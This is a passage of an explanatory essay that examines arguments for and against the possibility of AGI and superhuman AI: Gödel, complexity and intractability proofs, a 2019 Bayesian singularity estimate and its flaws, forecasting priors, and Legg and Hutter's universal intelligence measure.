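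Chalmers supports the second premise with the concept of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then improving the method produces AI+. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* notes that some of these steps follow almost directly from the definition of "extendible". The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the first AI will come from an extendible method. The main evidence for this claim is that all known software seems improvable.

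Some methods do not seem extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to produce geniuses by doing it better. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers put brain emulation in the same group. This matters because he also relies on emulation to support the first premise. A perfect copy of a brain would be AI, but people could make it without understanding it well enough to improve it. The surest route to human-level AI may therefore be a poor route beyond it. (A thousand copies of one good scientist, each running at ten times normal speed, might still outperform any individual. Whether that counts as greater intelligence depends on the definition of ASI.)

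### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that superhuman AI is impossible comes from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher John Lucas, from 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, used this result to argue that people can do something computers can't.

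1. Whatever a computer can prove, it proves by following the rules of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, there is a true sentence, its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true. (disputed)
4. So no computer can do everything a human mathematician can do.

The standard reply is that people cannot know their own consistency. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may have good reason to think so for a small, simple system. But if her own mathematical reasoning is a formal system, she would have to know that everything she could ever assert is free of contradiction. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this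 kind can prove its own consistency, and people do contradict themselves. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), mathematicians including Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman were right to worry about claims that treat human thought as infallible.

Critics have also applied the trick to Lucas, with the sentence "Lucas can't assert the truth of this statement". The sentence is false if he asserts it and true if he doesn't, in which case everyone except Lucas can say that it is true. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

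*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes Penrose's view as being that human thought may be computation in some sense, but not the kind that ordinary computers perform. Penrose has suggested that thought depends on a physical process, the collapse of quantum states in neurons. Other scientists answer that such states decay too quickly to affect how neurons fire. Even if Penrose were right, an engineer might build a device that used the same physics, so his argument would rule out one kind of computer but not every kind of machine. A computer that could not recognise its own Gödel sentence could also still be better than people at everything else.

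### The brain as a complex system

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible. Their argument does not rely on Gödel's theorem or unusual physics.

1. To build an AGI, people would need a mathematical model of human intelligence, or of something equally capable, that a computer can run.
2. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
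3. Nobody can model such a system well enough for this purpose. (disputed)
4. So nobody can build an AGI.

Much depends on what "well enough" means. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and weather models can produce realistic weather even though none can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. Similarly, an AGI would only have to think roughly as well as a capable person, without predicting what any particular person will think next.

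An opponent can also question whether an AGI needs a model of anything like the brain. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly exactly like pigeons. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that every known general intelligence is a complex system of the kind they describe. This is true, but there are very few examples to generalise from.

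### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, which implies that some possible program behaves like a person. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time by training on human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each example in the data pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. A situation is a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

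Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program's response to a randomly drawn situation is one a person might give. The fraction on the right is the score from blind guessing. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't eventually fall below 1/n^d for every fixed d. If each situation allows two responses and a person would give only one, guessing is right 50% of the time. With ε(n) = 1/n and situations of 1,000 bits, the program needs to be right only 50.1% of the time. Ingenia needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirements this weak so that real engineering, with messy data and higher standards, could only be harder.

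A problem of size n is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², and intractable otherwise. The difference becomes enormous as n grows. When n is 100, n² steps is only 10,000, while 2ⁿ steps would take a computer that performs a billion a second about 40 trillion years. The proof that Ingenia's problem is intractable compares it with another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance.

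In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit answer. The solver is promised that either a short, fast program predicts the answer every time, or no short program beats a coin flip by more than a negligible margin, and must say which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues derive the problem's intractability from a result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

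The argument then runs as follows.

1. No fast method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. A fast method for learning human-like behaviour from data would also give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. (disputed)
3. So no fast method can learn human-like behaviour from data.

To support the second premise, van Rooij and colleagues suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. They give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours. The method returns a program, which they test on fresh examples. They repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it clearly beats a coin flip, the promise implies that a perfect program exists. If not, very probably none exists. Every step is fast, so Ingenia's method would have made it possible to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which no fast method can do.

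Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can be at best a "decoy", which seems human until somebody tests it rigorously. This goes further than the mathematics, because intractability describes how quickly the computation needed grows as situations become more complex and sets no minimum number of years for situations of any particular size. They allow that learning may succeed in trivially simple situations, so the forecast also assumes that real human situations are complex enough to make learning infeasible.

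The theorem is also about AI that resembles people, not AI that outperforms them. In the formula, a response counts as correct only if a person might have given it, so a program that answered every hard mathematical question with a correct proof no human could have found might score very badly.

### Whose behaviour is in the data

The main objection, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that van Rooij and colleagues use one symbol, D, in two different ways. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they explain the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples. Their reduction therefore shows that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones to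 learn.

Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio ad absurdum. If "human behaviour" in the proof is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, every step still holds. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also make it intractable to learn whether an image is darker or brighter than a fixed level, which is trivial. These problems are learnable because their data have structure. Human behaviour also has structure; for example, chess players mostly make legal moves.

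A learning method can also have an inductive bias, meaning that it is suited to a particular kind of structure. This helps explain why some networks learn well from photographs. Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved that a suitable bias for human behaviour does not exist, though he does not claim that one does.

Before Guerzhoy's critique, van Rooij had stressed on social media that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes far too little. A fast program can scramble its input with a cryptographic function that no known method can learn to predict, and nobody has shown that human behaviour works like that. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That generality doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection,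 since the missing assumption is about the data. A later paper by van Rooij and Guest, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, still treats the intractability as established.

Defenders could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy gives two reasons why this may not work. If the data include the intermediate steps people write down, learning may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the problem may become hard in an uninteresting way, like predicting messages that people have encrypted with a secret random key. Defenders would have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to human intelligence.

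A result about training data supports each side a little. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved, under a standard assumption, that any fast program that generates examples of an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier part of the problem. This supports Guerzhoy's point that a problem can be hard in general without the available examples being hard. But the easier part may still be hard to learn. Yehuda and colleagues also found that common ways of generating data produce biased sets that make models look more accurate than they are, much as van Rooij and colleagues would expect.

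Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds a broader objection, aimed at anyone who thinks that the mind and its origins are both physical. A physical process on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly), then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This objection has some force against the claim that nothing could produce human-level intelligence in a feasible time, but less against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour.

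### What later AI results could change

Opponents can agree that each of these arguments is valid and still disagree about its conclusion, because anyone who rejects the conclusion can also reject a premise. Someone who is sure that trained machines will match people can infer that one of van Rooij and colleagues' premises is false, while someone who is sure they won't can take Chalmers's argument as a reason to doubt that the method will extend. A proof still requires judgement, but on a narrower question. Whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst possible data is a much clearer question than whether AGI is possible, and Guerzhoy could find the gap because van Rooij and colleagues had written out the reduction.

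AI results could help answer some of these questions. A working AGI would refute Landgrebe and Smith, and a superhuman one would prove that superhuman AI is possible. Neither would prove that a computer can reproduce a brain, since the machine might work differently. Chalmers's second premise would become testable once human-level AI existed. If decades of well-funded work then failed to improve on that AI, and no obvious defeater explained the failure, that would be evidence against the premise. Improvement in AI that is still below human level is weaker evidence for the premise, because a method might work well only until it had learned everything people could teach it.

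No mathematical achievement by a computer could refute Penrose's argument. Any theorem a computer proves is provable in some formal system, and his argument concerns a sentence that system cannot prove. Impressive computer proofs could still make the supposed human advantage look less important in practice.

No AI system could refute van Rooij and colleagues' mathematics either, since a machine that learned human behaviour would show only that human behaviour is not the worst case. Their prediction that trained systems, however impressive they seem, will differ greatly from people under rigorous testing is easier to test in principle. But they say that if an AI seems very human-like, “you are not testing it critically enough”. Unless they state in advance which tests would be critical enough, they can dismiss any success as a failure of testing. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates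 a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone proves that one is possible.

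## A 2019 attempt to compute the probability of the singularity

The proofs about superhuman AI help only people who already accept their premises. A probability could be more useful, because it can use evidence from existing machines before anyone has built an AGI. Lara, Lizcano and two colleagues from Madrid Open University tried to calculate one in *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019). They complained that they could find only estimates and opinions about the prospects of AGI, and offered what they called the first objective metric.

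They defined the "technological singularity" as the arrival of an AGI that surpasses humans and keeps improving itself until people can no longer control it. They assumed that people could copy such a machine and could not keep it secret, so the singularity depended only on whether anyone could build one. They concluded that there was an 83% chance AGI would arrive, but gave no date.

### From Polya's pattern to Bayes' theorem

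The method starts from the work of George Polya, a mathematician who studied how people gain confidence in things they haven't proved. His basic pattern is that if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. One of his examples is a conjecture about whole numbers that Leonhard Euler couldn't prove. Euler noticed that the conjecture implied something else he believed, that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), and he counted this in its favour. The mathematician Barry Mazur, who retells the story in *Is it plausible* (2023), finds this reasoning strange.

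Polya also gave rules for how strongly confirming a consequence B supports the claim A that implies it, and Lara and colleagues cite two of them. The less credible B was beforehand, the more its confirmation supports A. Confirming B makes A nearly certain if B would be hard to believe without A, but adds almost no support if B would be expected even if A were false.

Bayes' theorem turns these rules into numbers. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

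P(h|e) = P(e|h)P(h) / [P(e|h)P(h) + P(e|¬h)P(¬h)],

where P(h|e) is the probability of h given e, and ¬h means that h is false. The theorem is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is P(e|h)/P(e|¬h), which says how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

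Suppose half of a person's email is junk, and a certain word appears in 40% of junk messages and 2% of genuine ones. The prior odds of junk are 1:1, and the word is 20 times as common in junk, so a message containing it is junk with odds of 20:1, or a probability of about 95%. A word that appears in 40% of both kinds has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even though it is just as common in junk as the first word.

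Polya's rules follow from this. If A implies B, then P(B|A) is 1 and the ratio is 1/P(B|¬A). If A starts at 50%, observing a consequence that had a 1% chance without A raises the probability of A to 99%, while observing one that had a 95% chance without A raises it only to 51%.

Lara and colleagues argue that Bayes' formula is an adequate metric because it is a theorem and because it has worked in practice, for example in paternity tests, spam filters and breaking the Enigma code. The first reason is weaker than they suggest. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) calls Bayesian updating a consistency theorem, which gives the one coherent way to revise the probabilities a person already holds but doesn't make those probabilities sensible.

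The second reason is that somebody has to supply the probabilities for AGI by judgement, whereas a spam filter can get them by counting words in thousands of messages that people have already sorted. Nobody has a collection of worlds, sorted by whether AGI turned out to be achievable, in which to count chess victories. The philosopher John Norton, in *Material Induction* (2021), admires probabilistic methods but insists that background facts have to justify them in each new field.

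### Nine classes and seven milestones

Lara and colleagues divided intelligence into nine classes of ability, partly following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They then chose seven milestones:

- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- A DeepMind program taught itself the Atari game Breakout and found a strategy that people had not predicted.
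- AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, with a 37th move that defied human convention.
- AlphaZero, its successor, learned from scratch by playing against itself, and beat both AlphaGo and the best chess program.
- Libratus beat four professional poker players over 20 days in 2017.
- EQP, a theorem-proving program, proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996.
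- Watson, from IBM, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

They assigned each milestone a probability for each class. Anything that no theorem or law of nature rules out gets 50%. A working system can raise this to at most 75%, and higher values seem to be reserved for systems that solve a problem completely.

The paper prints only the running totals, but readers can calculate the inputs from them. Every class starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1, and each milestone multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), where q is the probability the researchers chose for that milestone and class. Under holism, for example, Breakout has a q of 0.75, which multiplies the odds by 3, and AlphaGo has a q of 0.8, which multiplies them by 4. The odds are then 12:1, a probability of 12/13, which matches the printed 0.92308. Of the 63 combinations of milestone and class, 38 have a q of 0.5 and leave the odds unchanged.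 The other 25 are as follows.

| Class | Milestones that count, with q | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Holism (building a higher intelligence from simpler parts) | Breakout 0.75, AlphaGo 0.80 | 0.92308 |
| Troubleshooting | Deep Blue 0.85, Breakout 0.80, AlphaGo 0.85, AlphaZero 0.90, Libratus 0.85, EQP 0.85 | 0.99997 |
| Learning | Breakout 0.90, AlphaGo 0.85, AlphaZero 0.95 | 0.99897 |
| Creativity | Breakout 0.85, AlphaGo 0.85, AlphaZero 0.95, Libratus 0.75, EQP 0.75 | 0.99982 |
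| Teleology (search for purposes) | Deep Blue 0.75, AlphaGo 0.75, AlphaZero 0.85, Libratus 0.75 | 0.99351 |
| Reasoning and inference | AlphaGo 0.75, AlphaZero 0.75, EQP 0.80, Watson 0.85 | 0.99512 |
| Proactivity (finding interesting problems) | none | 0.5 |
| Enantiodromia (overcoming apparent contradictions) | none | 0.5 |
| Disambiguation (resolving ambiguous language) | Watson 0.60 | 0.6 |

The final probability is the unweighted mean of the last column. The unrounded values give 0.834496158, which matches the printed result to all nine decimal places. Given this match, two printed values that differ from the calculation appear to be misprints. The paper has 0.999997 instead of 0.99997 for troubleshooting, and 0.999945 instead of 0.99945 for an intermediate creativity value.

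### What the average measures

None of the tests that follow comes from the paper. They are recalculations from its table.

If each final value is the probability that machines can achieve one ability, the mean of the values is the expected share of the nine abilities that machines can achieve, or about seven and a half of them. This is different from the probability of AGI, which requires all nine. Similarly, a traveller who is 90% sure of having her passport and 50% sure of having her ticket has at most a 50% chance of boarding, even though the mean of the two probabilities is 70%.

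If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the right calculation is to multiply their probabilities, which gives 13.7%. The abilities are probably not independent, since a machine good at learning may well be good at reasoning too. But however they depend on each other, the chance of having all nine can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which is 50%. So a probability of 83% is impossible if AGI needs every ability on the list. Lara and colleagues could reply that AGI needs only some of the abilities, but they would have to say which ones.

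With no evidence, the method returns 50%, because every class starts there. The paper's reason for this starting point is that nothing forbids the outcome. The same reason would apply to the claims that somebody in Madrid, Tokyo or Nairobi will build the first AGI. At most one of these claims can be true, so they can't all have a probability of 50%.

The result also depends little on the strength of the evidence, varying by about twelve percentage points between weak and conclusive evidence. If the first six classes were certain and the other three stayed the same, the mean would be 84.4%. If every informative q were only 0.6, so that each milestone was 1.5 times as likely with the ability as without it, the mean would still be 72.6%.

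Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied their probabilities instead of taking the mean, as Lara and colleagues did. They listed ten things that must happen before AI can do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043, such as the invention of the algorithms (60%), low enough running costs (16%) and no derailment by war (70%). The product is 0.4%, whereas the mean would have been 64%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying doesn't require the steps to be independent. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and that the method fails if AGI can be reached without one of the steps, though they think they have avoided this error.

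### Deep Blue and Polya's rule

Replacing the mean with a product would not fix the method, because the inputs break the rule that Lara and colleagues took from Polya. A likelihood ratio requires two estimates, the probability of the milestone if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The method takes only one number, q, and in effect uses 1 − q for the other. But the two probabilities need not add up to 1, because an event can be very likely either way. If Deep Blue's victory had a 95% chance if machines can achieve general problem-solving and a 90% chance if they can't, the ratio is 1.06, whereas the paper's q of 0.85 gives 5.67.

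Whether 5.67 is too high depends on whether winning at chess requires general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence and might get bored of chess. If he had been right, a victory like Deep Blue's would have been almost impossible without general intelligence, and therefore very strong evidence for it.

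Deep Blue did not work that way. After an earlier match in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine rested on "the narrowest possible principles". It could not learn, and it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that it won by brute force, at 200 million moves a second. Such a machine needs fast chips and good chess programmers, and both could exist whether or not general intelligence is achievable, so by Polya's rule its victory adds almost no support for the claim that general intelligence is achievable.

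Hofstadter drew much the same conclusion. After Deep Blue won the opening game in 1996, he told The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In Bayesian terms, he had raised his estimate of P(e|¬h), the chance of such a result without general intelligence. The philosopher Tim van Gelder disagreed, writing in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that it would be surprising if a machine could beat the greatest player in history and still be fundamentally stupid. He would presumably put P(e|¬h) much lower, and the ratio higher.

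The paper counts Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 but not its defeat in 1996, which provides another check on the 0.85. If a victory multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, a defeat should multiply them by 0.15/0.85. The 1996 match alone would then have cut the probability for troubleshooting from 50% to 15%, and the 1997 match would have brought it back to 50%. Nobody would reason this way about two matches a year apart, but these changes follow from the 0.85.

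Deep Blue's 0.85 doesn't fit the paper's own scale either. The paper's example of a system that would deserve more than 75% is a Deep Blue that had found the perfect strategy for chess, which the real one never did. Capping every q at 0.75 lowers the final mean only to 82.6%, so a reader wouldn't notice the problem from the result alone.

### Milestones that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios from several milestones is correct only if each ratio is conditioned on the earlier milestones. For two pieces of evidence, the second ratio should be P(e₂|e₁, h)/P(e₂|e₁, ¬h). Once AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, a stronger successor from the same company was likely whether or not AGI is achievable, so AlphaZero should have been treated as much weaker evidence than it would have been alone.

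All the evidence in the learning class comes from three DeepMind systems that share a basic approach, a neural network that learns from playing. Multiplying the evidence from each system as if it were unrelated to the others gives odds of 969:1. Counting the three as one piece of evidence, as strong as the strongest of them, gives odds of 19:1, which raises the chance that machines cannot achieve the ability from about one in a thousand to one in twenty. Making the same change in every class still leaves the mean at 81%.

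Lara and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from different kinds of task supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of one kind. They treat games that can be reduced to calculation as one case, represented by Deep Blue. Yet five of their seven milestones are games and a sixth is a quiz show. They say that similarly named systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero provide different evidence, but they don't show how different it is.

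Every milestone is also a success. The researchers acknowledge that many are missing and intend to add others, including musical and literary works. But since no q is below 0.5, adding more successes can only raise the probability. People would build some impressive narrow machines whether or not AGI is achievable, so a list of seven successes would be easy to compile either way. The lack of success in some areas should also count as evidence. Decades of research had produced nothing that Lara and colleagues would accept as proactivity, but they gave that class the same 50% it would have had if nobody had ever tried.

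Their conclusion even conflicts with the table. They compare AI in 2019 to computing before Alan Turing described a universal machine, when there were many special-purpose machines but nothing to integrate them. Yet in the table, holism, which they define as the ability to integrate intelligent parts, is at 92%.

### What survives, and what a better version would need

These objections are possible only because Lara and colleagues published their numbers. The paper replaces one large opinion about AGI with 25 small ones, a starting point and a rule for combining them, so it is not objective in the sense its abstract claims. But critics can disagree with it much more precisely than with a single opinion, because they can reject Deep Blue's 0.85, the starting 50% or the averaging and recalculate the result.

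Similar exercises have helped people locate disagreements elsewhere. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with two groups, one sceptical and one worried. Theoretical arguments mostly failed to persuade the sceptics, but they would change their views if AI demonstrated dangerous capabilities. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

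A defensible Bayesian calculation would start with a testable hypothesis. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson asks, for example, whether AGI will exist by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

It would also need a better reason for its starting point than the absence of a law against AGI. Davidson treats each year since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, as a trial that could have produced AGI but failed. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1/X. In his preferred version of the model, after N failed years the chance of success within the next m years is

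m / (X − 1 + N + m).

If the first year had a 50% chance, then X is 2. With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson calls that first-year chance implausibly high and prefers one between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on the record of other ambitious technologies. A value of 1/300 gives 16/379, or about 4%. Counting growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, instead of just years, raises his central estimate to 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. He calls these results degrees of belief and says that many of the inputs are highly subjective. But he argues for his starting point, and failures lower the probability in his method.

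For each new piece of evidence, forecasters would then need to state two likelihoods, one under each hypothesis, and both would have to take the earlier evidence into account. Forecasters should choose the milestones before they know the results, so that they can't pick only the successes. They should also say what a failure would mean, because a failure has to lower the probability if a success would raise it.

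McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of choosing such milestones, though they studied the risk of human extinction from AI rather than the arrival of AGI. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far each outcome would shift their beliefs. A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and its outcome would shift beliefs substantially. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. A popular question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14% of the maximum, while the best new question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale, scored 6.34%. The exact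 scores mean little with only eight respondents, but they suggest that the most discussed milestones may not be the most informative.

The rule for combining abilities would have to match the definition of AGI. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires achieving several separate goals, and found that this lowered the probability mainly in the first decades of research and made little difference to his figure for 2036. Anyone who publishes such a calculation should show, as he does, how the answer changes with each doubtful input.

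Independent researchers could then test the model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that people outside the AI companies challenge the main assumptions of influential forecasting models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. (Language models drafted most of the report, under human direction.) They also note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate a model against. The 83% estimate could never become a resolved forecast because it has no date.

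## Measures of intelligence that make no reference to people

An estimate of the probability of AGI depends on what "AGI" means, and most definitions compare the machine with people. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence mathematically, so that the same measure could be applied to a person, a monkey, a chess program and a machine far more intelligent than any of them.

### The case for leaving people out

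Intelligence tests designed for people work badly on machines. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that some of these tests include memory and arithmetic, which people once regarded as hallmarks of intelligence but which are trivial for a computer. Writing a separate test for each kind of system would not solve this, because nobody could compare scores from different tests.

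Tests based on human abilities also have a ceiling. Two systems that score 100% on the ten-component scale of Hendrycks and colleagues look equally intelligent, even if one is far more intelligent than the other. People may not be the right model for intelligence, either. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil says that humans easily fall for fallacies and aren't very good at logic or arithmetic, so a system that behaves like a human is not necessarily intelligent.

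A measure that makes no reference to people can't show that a system is superhuman unless someone also scores people on it. Legg and Hutter admitted that without experiments it was hard to know how well a person would do on the more complex parts of their measure. They also co-wrote a 2026 Google DeepMind paper with Genewein and colleagues, which takes inspiration from their measure but still defines AGI and ASI by comparison with people.

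### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts in. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a longer presentation of the same measure, gives the example of a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins,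 the best strategy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is the universal computer or programming language used to measure all program lengths.

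The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. The digits of π have a low complexity even though they look patternless, because a short program can generate them.

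The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of an environment, and each additional bit of complexity halves it. The environments can't all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think that intelligence includes using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Their example is a test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The examiner expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers and then gives 58.

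The reference machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

The definition has some sensible consequences. Deep Blue, whose chess victory counted heavily in the 2019 calculation by Lara and colleagues, would score very low. It earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess is complex enough to carry little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would outscore an agent that acts at random, because it could exploit at least some regularities in a huge number of environments.

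### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each one a starting probability equal to its weight in the formula. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when what it expects to learn would increase that reward.

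AIXI gets the highest score more or less by definition, since it maximises the quantity that the formula measures. But it does not do best in every environment. A dedicated chess program could beat it at first, because AIXI would have to work out from the rewards what game it was playing.

Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Finding an environment's complexity would require checking programs from shortest to longest until one produces it. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the score is incomputable. Anyone who finds a program that produces an environment knows that the environment's complexity is at most that program's length, but they generally can't show that no shorter program exists, because some shorter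 candidates may still be running.

Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the calculation possible in principle. They thought this also better matched the ordinary idea of simplicity, since few people would call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. According to Genewein and colleagues, some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the straightforward ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

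The score is also hard to apply to a modern chatbot, because AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, whereas a chatbot has already learned from much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the fair comparison is between AIXI and the chatbot's architecture and training method, or between the chatbot and an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

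The most serious objection is that the score depends on the reference machine. Suppose there were only three environments. Agent A masters the first two and fails in the third, while agent B does moderately well in the first two and masters the third. The environments have complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits on one reference machine, and 10, 3 and 2 bits on another.

| Environment | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Reward of A | Reward of B |
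|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 and B scores about 0.188. On the second, A scores about 0.126 and B about 0.313. The ranking reverses even though the agents are the same.

Defenders can point to a theorem that limits how much an object's complexity can depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs using an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreters in both directions are at most c bits long, an object's complexity on the two machines can differ by at most c bits. That difference hardly matters for a very complex object. But in the score, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight can differ by a factor of up to 2^c. A difference of 8 bits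 was enough to reverse the ranking above. With interpreters of 100 bits, about as many as a dozen letters of text take up, the theorem allows weights to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

A contrived reference machine can even put an absurd agent near the top. Consider an agent that always presses "left", and an environment that gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for pressing "left" but stops permanently once the agent presses anything else. If the reference machine gives this environment a one-bit program, and every other environment needs ten bits more than it would on an ordinary machine, the agent that always presses "left" scores at least 0.5. Any agent that starts by pressing something else scores less than 0.001, however well it does in other environments. AIXI, defined with this machine, would therefore have to start by pressing "left".

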